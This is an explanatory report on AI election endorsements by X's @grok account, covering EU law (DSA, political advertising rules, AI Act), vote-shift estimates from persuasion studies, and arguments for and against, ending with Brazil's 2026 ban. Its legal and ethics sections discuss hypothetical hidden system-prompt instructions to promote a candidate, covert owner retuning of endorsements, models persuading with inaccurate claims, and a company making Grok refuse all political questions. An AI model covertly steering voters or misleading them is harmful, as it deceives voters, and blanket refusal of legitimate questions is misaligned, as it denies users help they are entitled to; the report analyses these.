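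In the Grok case, the Commission is examining whether X should have sent it a separate risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. If the Commission decides that it should have, X would find it hard to launch something like a Grok voting guide without first assessing the election risk.

On the same day, the Commission extended the 2023 case to cover how X manages the risks of its feed. The extension includes all systemic risks and the planned switch to a Grok-based feed, according to Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. Because those risks include risks to elections, the Commission could ask how the feed treats @grok's endorsements, but it hasn't said it will. It can impose interim measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes. Vergnolle still treated the Grok investigation as open on 3 December 2026.

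The Commission's most direct election case concerns TikTok. The Commission opened the case in December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election, and it was still open in February 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

### Is an unpaid post political advertising?

The EU's political advertising regulation and AI Act could also apply to the same post. *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework*, a study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, counts both among the main EU laws that affect elections.

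Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political ads to carry a label and identify their sponsor. The EU's definition of political advertising depends less on payment than US law does, where it matters a great deal that nobody pays to place an @grok reply. The definition covers messages by or for political actors, such as parties and candidates, and messages "liable and designed to influence" how people vote. Under the regulation, political advertising normally involves payment, in-house activities or an advertising campaign, so a company's unpaid work on its own message can count.

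SpaceX doesn't become a political actor just because Musk supports candidates. If A's party asked for the post, however, the company would be publishing it for a political actor. Without such a request, the outcome depends on whether the post is "liable and designed" to influence votes. A post that says "Vote for A" is clearly liable to do so. It was probably also designed to if someone wrote A's name into the system prompt, but probably not if Grok found the name through a search. The same distinction determines whose speech the post is.

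Under the regulation, political views that someone publishes under editorial responsibility also aren't advertising unless a third party pays for them. Neither are views that people express in a personal capacity, but a company's AI account probably can't speak in a personal capacity. The editorial exemption would fit an endorsement that SpaceX's editors had chosen and reviewed.

The regulation is therefore most likely to cover a hidden instruction to promote A in thousands of replies that no editor sees. Even then, enforcement could be difficult because most of the duties fall on businesses that provide advertising services to a sponsor, and X would be publishing its own group's message.

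X doesn't accept political ads in the EU, according to its 2025 report, but it would have to decide whether that policy also stops it from promoting @grok's endorsement for free. If SpaceX bought ads for the endorsement on another platform, it would be the sponsor of a political ad. In the three months before an election, the regulation prohibits selling political advertising services to companies under non-EU control, so SpaceX couldn't lawfully buy the ads then.

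### Is Grok a high-risk AI system?

The AI Act sets stricter duties for AI that it classifies as high-risk, including systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or people's voting behavior. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

Grok can influence votes, but the category depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the supplier specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Grok's maker offers it as a general assistant, and X lists keeping it politically unbiased among its aims. An ordinary general-purpose chatbot is therefore probably outside the category, even if many people ask it for voting advice.

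If X added a button labeled "Who should I vote for?", influencing voters would plausibly become part of Grok's purpose, even if the model itself stayed the same. X could answer that it was only helping people apply their own views, as StemWijzer does. A campaign that used the developer interface to build a chatbot for winning over undecided voters could not use that defense. It would probably take on the supplier's duties, because it had given a general model a high-risk purpose.

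A secret instruction in the system prompt to recommend A is a harder case, because the definition relies heavily on the company's documents, and those would still describe a neutral assistant. But a regulator could reasonably treat the instruction as better evidence of the purpose than anything in the advertising.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so they won't apply to France's presidential election, due in spring 2027.

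The Act also has a lighter rule for AI-written text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The publisher must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The @grok account's name and profile probably make the AI authorship clear enough to readers on X, but a cropped screenshot may not.

### Is the election duty too vague?

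The DSA does not define a negative effect on an election. Campaigns and newspaper endorsements are also meant to influence how people vote. If @grok persuades people to vote for one candidate, supporters of rival candidates may disagree about whether it did harm or provided useful information. A company that misjudges this risks a very large fine, so it may decide it is safest to have Grok refuse all political questions, including useful ones about candidates' records.

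The worry is greater because the enforcer is the Commission, a political institution most of whose members belong to parties. Some of the parties @grok might recommend want to reduce the Commission's powers. The FCC's treatment of ABC shows how a regulator can use its powers to put pressure on speech it dislikes.

Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* reports that the US government has likened the DSA to censorship. The European Board for Digital Services' first report warned that too much moderation by platforms can itself harm civic discourse and free expression, which the article considers a tactical response to that criticism.

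The response has a basis in the law, even if it is tactical. Negative effects on free expression are also a systemic risk under Article 34, and Article 35 requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures. The guidelines specifically mention political expression, parody and satire when they discuss lawful AI content that can influence voters. A company that made Grok refuse everything political would therefore have to explain why a narrower measure wasn't enough.

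So far there is more evidence of weak supervision than of excessive caution. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews elections in Romania, Germany and Poland in 2024 and 2025 and finds the law's record "sobering." X left Grok out of three annual reports and has not yet received a penalty for it. This evidence doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because people rarely hear about the answers a company decided not to allow. Stricter enforcement could also make companies more cautious.

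The objection is strongest against a duty to treat candidates evenly, because there is no agreed measure of balance. It is much weaker against checks for false statements, hidden instructions or a secret boost from the feed, because the Commission can make these checks without deciding whether A deserves anyone's vote. The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty by revising its guidelines to say that naming a candidate is not in itself a negative effect, and that it will judge AI accounts on accuracy, disclosure and amplification.

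## How many votes an AI endorsement could move

In a state with five million voters, an @grok endorsement of candidate A might win A anywhere from three to 15,000 extra votes. The range is wide because nobody has measured how many voters such a post reaches or how much it sways them. Experiments on AI persuasion help estimate the persuasive effect, but most tested long conversations, and a public reply may be only a sentence or two.

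### The calculation

The estimated number of votes A gains is the number of voters multiplied by the share who see the endorsement, the persuasion effect, and the share of that effect that remains when people vote. The persuasion effect is how much a message changes support for a candidate, in percentage points.

If 2% of the five million voters see the post, it reaches 100,000 people. If it raises support for A among them by one percentage point and the effect lasts, A gains 1,000 votes. If all 1,000 of those voters would otherwise have chosen B, the other leading candidate, B also loses 1,000 votes and the margin moves by 2,000. If they would have stayed home or voted for a minor candidate, the margin moves by only 1,000.

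An effect averaged over all readers already accounts for those who support A, so subtracting them from the audience would count them twice. If researchers measured the effect only among people who didn't already support A, it applies only to that part of the audience.

| Change to the starting example | Votes A gains |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 0.2% of voters see the post | 100 |
| 10% of voters see the post | 5,000 |
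| The effect is 0.1 points | 100 |
| The effect is 3 points | 3,000 |
| A third of the effect is left when people vote | 333 |
| The effect applies only to the half of readers who don't already support A | 500 |

The inputs multiply, so errors in several of them compound. A gains about three votes if reach is 0.2% and a third of a 0.1-point effect lasts, but 15,000 if reach is 10% and a three-point effect lasts in full. A gain of 1,000 votes would have been enough in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 out of almost six million, but very few statewide races are that close.

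An endorsement posted a month before election day loses much of its effect by then, but one posted the evening before reaches many people who have already voted. If 40% of the 100,000 readers had voted early, A would gain 600 votes instead of 1,000.

### How many voters would see it

Mei and colleagues' 2025 counts are the best evidence on the reach of @grok's replies. The replies averaged 147 views each, so about 680 replies would collect 100,000 views. But if only one view in 50 came from a voter in A's state who had not already been counted, reaching 100,000 of those voters would take about 34,000 replies.

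At the average number of views per reply, the account's roughly 4.4 million replies in the last week of August 2025 would have drawn about 650 million views. If the account were equally busy in the week before the midterms and one reply in 1,000 recommended a candidate, an even spread over the 470 congressional races would give each race about nine recommendations and 1,400 views. Even if every viewer could vote in that race, a one-point effect would yield 14 votes. Famous races would get more recommendations, and obscure ones might get none.

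A single endorsement that the company chose to promote could matter more than thousands of replies. The Grok account's marketing video of August 2025 had more than 78 million views. If one in 50 of those views came from a different voter in A's state, the video would have reached 1.56 million voters there, almost a third of the electorate. That estimate is probably too high, since people watch videos more than once.

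Surveys measure how many people use AI for election information, and most of that use is private. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults use chatbots for this purpose. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). A poll published on 8 October by AP-NORC, a joint center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

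The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Pew counted people who said they were using chatbots, while AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to use AI, some of whom never will. "AI" is also broader than "chatbot," so a person who reads the AI summary above search results might say yes to AP-NORC's question and no to Pew's.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a third survey, with a result in between. In May, 15% of registered voters told the polling firm Change Research that they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 68% said the same of news articles. Like Pew's question, this one named chatbots, but it was about future use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that about 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information around Britain's 2024 general election.

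None of these figures shows how many people saw an endorsement. If Pew's 8% held in the example state, 400,000 voters would be using chatbots. If all of them asked ChatGPT whom to vote for, and it recommended someone as rarely as it did in the Princeton test (2 answers in 576), only about 1,400 would get a recommendation. If one in 20 of those changed their vote, that would be 70 votes, some for each side. A slight slant in the other answers could move more votes, since shifting the 400,000 by just 0.1 points would be worth 400 votes.

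### What conversations with AI can do

Two large studies published in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, measured how much a conversation with a language model changes people's political views.

The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, is closer to an endorsement than the other study because it concerned candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Support for the model's candidate rose by around two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of the change remained a month later. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai cite an estimate that political advertising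 shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

People who had opposed the model's candidate moved the most. Science in Poland, citing study co-author Czarnek, reported that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3.

These points can't go straight into the vote calculation. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 still votes for Trump, but a rise from 49 to 51 may change a vote. Futurism reports a measure closer to votes, the share of participants who changed their choice of candidate. It was about one in 21 for the Harris bot and one in 35 for the Trump bot. Futurism describes these as shares of all participants, but they are more likely shares of those who didn't already back the bot's candidate, since only those people could switch to that candidate.

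If half the participants supported Harris from the start, one in 21 of the rest would be about 2.4% of everyone. At that rate, candidate A in the starting example would gain 2,400 votes right after the conversation, or 800 if a third of the effect lasted until the election. These estimates rely on the choices people reported to researchers, and nobody checked how they voted.

The effects were larger where people probably had weaker opinions. They reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. In Canada, more than 1,500 voters talked with a model supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the 2025 election, and the effect was nearly three times the American one. An AI recommendation for a county office might therefore move a larger share of its readers than one for president, although fewer people would see it.

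*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, was far bigger but tested policy opinions instead of candidates. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Grok 3 moved opinion by about 9 points and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o by nearly 12. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, close to the one-third that remained in the *Nature* study.

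Both studies found that models persuade mainly by supplying facts, or what look like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals, and found that instructing the model to provide information worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, so a single public reply to a whole thread may be almost as persuasive as replies tailored to each reader.

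The claims don't all have to be true to persuade voters. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to stress information, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of both studies, also warned that accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out.

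### From nine minutes to one line

The conversations in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average. An @grok reply takes seconds to read, and a user scrolling through a thread may not finish it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with 10.5 for a conversation with the same model. Other studies also suggest that text can persuade without dialogue. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that written messages from language models changed views even on divisive proposals such as an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

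So a public reply that only says "Vote for A" is probably weakened more by its lack of reasons than by the lack of a conversation. A 200-word reply would have room for several reasons. When researchers in Canada kept the model from referring to facts, its effect fell by more than half. In the American experiment, explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies.

Experiments also differ from X in how much attention people give the message. Researchers pay participants, keep them on the page and ask for their opinion minutes later. On X, people can swipe straight to the next post, and other users may have answered @grok's reply with insults or counterarguments. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the difficulty of reaching people as one reason to think that fears about AI and elections are overblown.

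Conversations with chatbots may not persuade people better than ordinary advertising does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared them with real 30- to 60-second videos of a person arguing for a position, and found the chatbots no more persuasive. If a full conversation only matches a short video, a single line of text should persuade less than either.

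However, participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), while a reader of @grok may take its answer for a neutral judgment. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an earlier experiment, suggests that a model can sway voters even when nobody has told it to. After 935 registered voters each had five exchanges about politics with one of three such models, Biden's lead over Trump in the group grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

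One point is therefore a generous estimate of the effect on bystanders, but it may be too low for the person who asked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat facing 61 candidates for governor. He narrowed them to two with Claude's help, asked it about strategy, and filled out his whole ballot in under half an hour. A voter in that position wants a recommendation and may well follow the one the AI gives.

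The voters who ask Grok for a recommendation could therefore matter more than the people who see its replies. Suppose 1,000 voters in candidate A's state tag @grok, each gets a recommendation of A, and one in 20 switches to A as a result. A would gain 50 votes. The replies would also collect 147,000 views. If one view in 50 came from another voter in the state, and seeing the reply raised support for A among those voters by 0.1 percentage points, A would gain about three more votes.

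### When an endorsement is a surprise

Newspapers are a closer comparison, since their endorsements are public, brief and addressed to everyone. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight (2011) compared newspaper readers' voting intentions before and after their papers endorsed a presidential candidate in 2000 and 2004. Endorsements moved readers, but mostly when they were unexpected. A left-leaning paper that endorsed the Democrat had less influence than a neutral or right-leaning paper that did the same.

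A predictable endorsement gives voters little information. If a newspaper always backs Democrats, readers learn nothing about this year's Democrat from its support. But if a newspaper that usually backs Republicans endorses the Democrat, readers may infer that the Democrat is unusually good or the Republican unusually bad.

Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz (2009) found a much larger effect in Britain, where several newspapers, including *The Sun*, switched to Labour before the 1997 election. They estimated that the switch persuaded between 10% and 25% of those papers' readers to vote Labour. But these were regular readers who also got months of friendlier coverage, so the estimate is weak evidence for the effect of one post.

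By Chiang and Knight's reasoning, the effect of a Grok recommendation depends on what readers expect of Grok. If they expect it to favor Republicans because Musk owns it, they will discount its Republican picks and give more weight to its Democratic ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, each seen by 1,000 voters, 92 are for Republicans and 8 are for Democrats. If every recommendation moves its readers by one percentage point, Republicans gain 920 votes and Democrats 80, a net Republican gain of 840. But if an expected pick moves readers by 0.2 points and a surprising one by 2, Republicans gain 184 votes and Democrats 160, a net Republican gain of only 24.

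That result requires readers to know about the lean and discount it heavily. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how much less a chatbot persuades people who have been told it is biased against their party. In a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, GPT-4.1 argued against an economic misconception that each participant held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head with a politician from that party.

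The warning reduced the model's effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued more. The share of strong believers who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Still, most of the persuasion survived an explicit warning, so the discount was much smaller than in the example above. A 28% cut would reduce the 1,000 votes in the starting example to 720.

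This experiment is one of the closest so far to a test of a partisan AI endorsement, but it concerned economic beliefs in a private chat. Another 2026 experiment, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through either a person or a chatbot. Experiments with written policy arguments have found that telling readers an AI wrote the arguments makes little difference. No published experiment appears to have shown voters a platform's own AI account endorsing a real candidate and then measured their choice.

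### What X's feed does to its users

An AI account's posts reach many readers through the platform's feed, and a field experiment shows that X's feed can change political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of two feeds in the summer of 2023. One showed posts in chronological order from accounts they followed. The other was X's algorithmic feed, which chooses and ranks posts and adds some from accounts they didn't follow. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

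About a quarter of participants had used the chronological feed before. Those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, demoted traditional news media, and led people to follow conservative activists. Turning it off had no comparable effect on people who already used it, probably because they kept following the accounts it had shown them.

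Party identification did not detectably change in either group. Seven weeks of a different feed is far more exposure than one @grok reply, so it would be surprising if a single reply changed anyone's party. But people change whom they vote for more easily than they change parties, and the experiment didn't measure votes.

The test also took place before X let users tag @grok and before the company planned to base the feed on Grok, so repeating it today could give different results. In the test, X's feed changed what people thought was important without changing their party, and an AI account's choice of issues could do the same.

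### Advice that moves votes in both directions

A recommendation can change many votes and still help neither party, if it sends some voters to one party and others to the other. Tools that match voters to candidates are supposed to work like this.

*Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, from Stanford Impact Labs, describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI guide that drew on Ballotpedia, and the rest used whatever source of election information they preferred. Those with the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party, and they chose candidates closer to their own policy views. The guide evidently affected some choices, but because it matched people to candidates, the changes needn't have favored one side.

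Macdonald (2026), at the University of Toronto, reports a more recent test of a voting-advice chatbot. The chatbot improved people's understanding of where parties stood by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and by about 4 on other issues, but it had little effect on their party preference or voting intention.

Researchers have studied older online voting aids for longer. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with more than 70,000 users in nine countries, which found that these tools raised turnout and had a significant effect on vote choice. It also cites a Dutch study that found a substantial effect on party choice, especially among undecided voters. People who use a voting aid have asked for help, so they resemble the voter who tags @grok more than the strangers who read the answer.

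The effect of an AI's advice on an election result depends on which way it moves voters. Suppose 1,000 people switch between candidates A and B because of the advice. If 520 switch to A and 480 to B, A's margin improves by 80 votes. If 920 switch to A and 80 to B, it improves by 1,680. The AI has changed the same number of minds in both cases, so we can't tell how much a model helps a party just from how persuasive it is.

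### One lean in hundreds of races

The starting example moves the margin by 2,000 votes out of five million, or 0.04 percentage points. A shift that small rarely decides an election by itself. But one model answers questions about every race, and if it leans the same way in all of them, the small shifts don't cancel out.

If 40 of the 435 House races would finish within five points, with margins spread evenly over that range, the favored party would lose about 20 of them, or four for each point of margin. A shift of 0.04 points in every race would then gain it 0.16 seats on average, or about one seat every six elections. With the most generous inputs, 10% reach and a lasting three-point effect, the margin would move by 0.6 points and the party would gain 2.4 seats. That could decide control of the House when the parties are nearly tied. If the model instead endorsed each party in a random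 half of the races, the average gain would be zero.

Many recommendations would be wasted because they concern seats that aren't in doubt. Сизов reports that in Convovo's test, Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones. A campaign would spend its money on the 40 close races, but an AI account that only answers questions can't focus on them unless its owner promotes its posts about those races.

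A political lean can also persist when the advice is good on average. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) told Google's Gemini 3 Flash where each of 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election stood on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them. They then asked which party each person should vote for. They compared the answers with a formula that picks the party closest to the voter, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions and giving more weight to the issues the voter cared about.

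Gemini agreed with the formula for just under 70% of voters. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had chosen. But it named the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever named two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Most users would have no reason to complain, and the pattern only appears when someone adds up thousands of answers.

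The number of votes such a pattern moves depends on how many people follow the advice, which the study didn't test. If the formula would recommend a party to 20 of every 100 users, the model recommends it to 30, and one user in 20 follows the model's advice, the party gains half a percentage point among users. If 8% of voters use the model for advice, the gain is 0.04% of the total vote, or 2,000 votes in an electorate of five million.

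Different models, such as Grok and GPT, may also offset each other for someone who asks both, but most people probably ask only one, and they may choose it because they like its politics. If so, most of a partisan model's users already agree with its views, and it persuades fewer people.

### Why the 2026 results can't settle it

Nobody can tell from the 2026 election results how many votes @grok moved, if any. Without a record of the account's recommendations that year, researchers can't identify which voters saw one, and they would also need to know how those people would have voted otherwise.

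Comparing Grok's users with other voters would reveal little about how many votes its endorsements moved. If Republicans are more likely to use Grok, its users will vote Republican more often whatever it tells them. Other influences, including Musk's own posts and his very large spending, pushed voters in the same direction. The conservative voter guides that Grok cited are a particular problem because a guide could both persuade a voter directly and supply the name in Grok's answer.

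The likely effect is also too small to see in the vote totals. Polls regularly miss the final margin by several points, while the shift in the starting example is 0.04 points.

An experiment could isolate the effect by hiding @grok's recommendations from a random group of users and comparing how the two groups voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in an evenly divided electorate, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. The X feed experiment had fewer than 5,000 in total. Asking people beforehand how they planned to vote would considerably reduce the number needed, since most people vote as they planned.

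Without that adjustment, each group would need almost four million people to detect a true effect of 0.1 points. Only X could run a test that large, and even X would have to rely on what users said about their votes, because the ballot is secret.

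## Whether a company's AI should endorse candidates

US law would probably let SpaceX endorse a candidate through @grok as long as no campaign was involved. Whether the company should do so, and whether a government should be able to stop it, are separate questions. Brazil has gone furthest in stopping such endorsements. In March 2026, its electoral court banned AI systems from recommending candidates, even to users who ask.

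### The case for allowing it

Newspapers have endorsed candidates for well over a century, and few people think a democracy should stop them. The owner of a social network seems entitled to do the same. But an AI account's endorsement is often unlike an editorial. An editorial board settles on one choice per race, whereas @grok may name a candidate whom nobody at the company chose. Defenders can fairly reply that the company should then appoint editors, not stay silent, but this only supports endorsements that somebody has reviewed.

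AI models also lean politically whether or not they endorse anyone. Researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' answers to political questions, according to The New Republic. The raters, including Democrats, thought that nearly every major model leaned left. If a company declared its AI's preference, readers would at least know which bias to allow for.

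Declaring a preference is better than concealing it, but the declaration works only if readers discount the AI's answers enough and it covers the bias that matters. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about bias removed only 28% of a chatbot's persuasive effect. A voter also learns little from an open Senate endorsement about how the same model describes the candidates for county judge, and a company can declare one preference while concealing others.

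Adults are also free to ask for advice. The New Republic retells a New York Times story about a Baltimore man who spent around 20 hours researching one ballot but only an hour on the next, with Claude summarizing the candidates. Anyone who wants to forbid a chatbot from also recommending a candidate has to explain why he may ask a neighbor or a party volunteer for a recommendation. Critics can answer that no neighbor advises millions of people. A stronger objection is that the argument applies only to the person who asked. Other people also read a public @grok recommendation, so the freedom to seek advice supports private recommendations much better than public endorsements.

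Refusing to endorse also has effects. A voter who faces 61 candidates for governor and gets no help may pick a familiar name or skip the race. A model that won't recommend anyone still has to mention someone first when it names several candidates. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports on a survey by FGV, a Brazilian university and research institution, in which AI systems avoided recommending a vote but named President Lula before his rival Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both.

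Caparroz warns against reading this as a political preference. Lula was the sitting president, which may explain the order, though alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first. Opponents of endorsements can accept all this and still argue that a model should compare the candidates in random order without choosing one. The downside of refusing is therefore a good argument against chatbots that won't discuss elections at all, but a weaker argument for chatbots that endorse a candidate.

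### The case against it

Readers may assume that an AI is neutral. Robert Siebelink, the Californian who filled out his ballot with Claude, told the Times that it felt like having an expert in his corner. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has claimed that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. The New Republic traced that number to Anthropic's research on its own users. The number covers every kind of question, so people may check answers about politics more often.

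The Stanford and Dartmouth study is some evidence against this worry, since its raters readily saw a slant. But the researchers had asked them to look for one, and people scrolling through a thread get no such prompt. A company could reduce the confusion by posting "SpaceX endorses A," which hardly anyone would mistake for a neutral finding. The worry applies mainly to posts that say "A is the best choice" without explanation.

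SpaceX also owns the model that writes the recommendation, the network that carries it and the feed software that determines how many people see it. Newspaper owners also control their front pages, and readers can stop using X or a newspaper. But B's campaign probably needs X to publish its own messages, in a way it doesn't need a hostile newspaper, and the company's software affects how many people see B's posts.

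Musk already uses the network to endorse candidates under his own name, and a ban on AI endorsements would not stop him. The objection to AI endorsements is therefore partly an objection to one person owning so much, which no rule about @grok would change. But the AI account adds the ability to answer each voter individually when they ask.

A related worry is that a single model can favor the same party in every race. Political parties also urge people to vote for all their nominees, but voters expect that from a party. Competition between models is a better reply to the worry. Grok and GPT picked opposite parties in Convovo's test, so a voter who asked both would see that the answer depends on the model, though few voters are likely to ask both.

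Finally, no editor is responsible for the endorsement. The company can still be held responsible, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's mistake about a refund. But a refund rule has a correct answer, and the airline could repay the money. There is no agreed correct answer to "who should I vote for?", and a voter who regrets following the advice can't take the vote back. The company can explain how its AI chose the candidate, but it can't do that well if nobody there knows.

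### An account that defies its owner

If Musk wanted one candidate to win and @grok kept recommending another, that would be good evidence that the owner doesn't control everything the account posts. It would weaken the argument about concentrated power, but only for as long as the owner tolerated it. Grok's answers favoring Harris in 2024 and Virginia's Democrats in 2025 came close to such a case, although they were apparently private.

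The comparison with newspapers also fails here, because the company disagrees with its own account's endorsement. A columnist who defies a newspaper's owner can defend the column, but nobody at the company would defend @grok's support for B. The company could publicly disown the recommendation or stop the account from naming candidates in that race. Otherwise, voters receive advice that nobody takes responsibility for.

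### An account retuned after a complaint

Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media." On 7 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Around that time, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. This answer was about a party rather than a candidate, and it is unclear whether Musk drove the change.

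If the AI's endorsement changed from "Vote for B" to "Vote for A" because the owner complained, and the company didn't announce the change, readers would mistake the owner's choice for the model's analysis. Supporters of open endorsements can't defend this, because their argument depends on readers knowing whose preference they are getting.

Newspaper owners overrule their editors too. In October 2024, Washington Post owner Jeff Bezos stopped the paper's planned endorsement of Kamala Harris. The Post's journalists reported that he had made the decision, several members of the editorial board stepped down, and many readers canceled their subscriptions. If an owner changed an AI's endorsement, the model couldn't resign or call a reporter. Unless an engineer did, outsiders would have to notice the change in the model's answers.

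### An account that matches voters to candidates

Matching each user to a candidate by stated values looks the most defensible, because the company doesn't decide what the voter should want. It still has to decide how much each issue counts. Suppose A agrees with a voter on 80% of tax questions and 50% of climate questions, while B agrees on 40% and 90%:

| Weight on taxes | Weight on climate | A's score | B's score |
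|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 62 | 70 |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 65 |
| 60% | 40% | 68 | 60 |

If the voter doesn't say which issue matters more, the weight the model assigns to each issue determines which candidate scores highest. A model that assigned the same weights for everybody would favor one candidate while appearing to serve each voter's values. The solution is to ask voters which issues matter more to them, show them the scores and let them change the weights.

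The best AI voting advice draws on the values of the person asking, so it is the kind that least needs a public account. A private chat has room to discuss those values, but a public reply of a few hundred characters is too short, and the other people in the thread have values of their own.

### What the companies say they do

OpenAI told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates," according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The company's test for political bias, published in October 2025, counts a model as biased if it presents a political opinion as its own. "Vote for A" would fail that test, but "A is closest to the views you gave me" might pass.

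Anthropic's published test, from November 2025, gives Claude paired requests from opposite political sides and checks whether it treats them alike. A model could pass by recommending the best-matching candidate to every voter or by refusing to recommend one to anyone, and Claude has done some of each. It advised Taylor to vote for Karen Bass. But *Boca de IA* (2026), a study of seven chatbots by ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, reports that when asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude replied that a personal recommendation wouldn't be appropriate.

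Google had Gemini decline many election questions in 2024 and send users to its search engine. When AFP asked about Gemini's answers in Brazil, Google said the answers depend on users' prompts and don't necessarily reflect the company's views. If Google holds to that, it can't easily claim a recommendation by Gemini as its own endorsement.

When Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models lean left, blamed the training data, and advertised the new model's lean as "comparable to Grok," according to The New Republic. That comparison doesn't address what the model may recommend. Meta's practice has also changed abruptly. In March 2026, its assistant blocked ITS Rio's election questions in Brazil. By May, after Meta had replaced the underlying model, every answer the institute analyzed ranked candidates.

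Grok's maker advertises it as a "truth-seeking AI companion." That slogan doesn't settle whether Grok should endorse candidates, because a truth-seeking model could still endorse the candidate it judged better. X's stated aim of keeping Grok politically unbiased fits badly with endorsements, but it isn't a promise never to make one.

These positions mostly concern a model's answers in general, but a public account needs its own rule. A company could reasonably let its chatbot match a voter to a candidate in private while forbidding its public account from recommending one.

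### Brazil's ban

In 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which writes the detailed rules for the country's elections and judges disputes about them, barred AI systems from recommending candidates. Under its *Resolução nº 23.755*, companies that offer AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates or parties, even at a user's request. Their systems also may not give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favor or disfavor anyone "directly or indirectly."

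The judges approved the resolution unanimously on 2 March 2026. Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted it, said the ban was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The ban applies to both public posts and private chats. It even forbids matching voters to candidates by the voters' stated values, which is the most defensible kind of advice.

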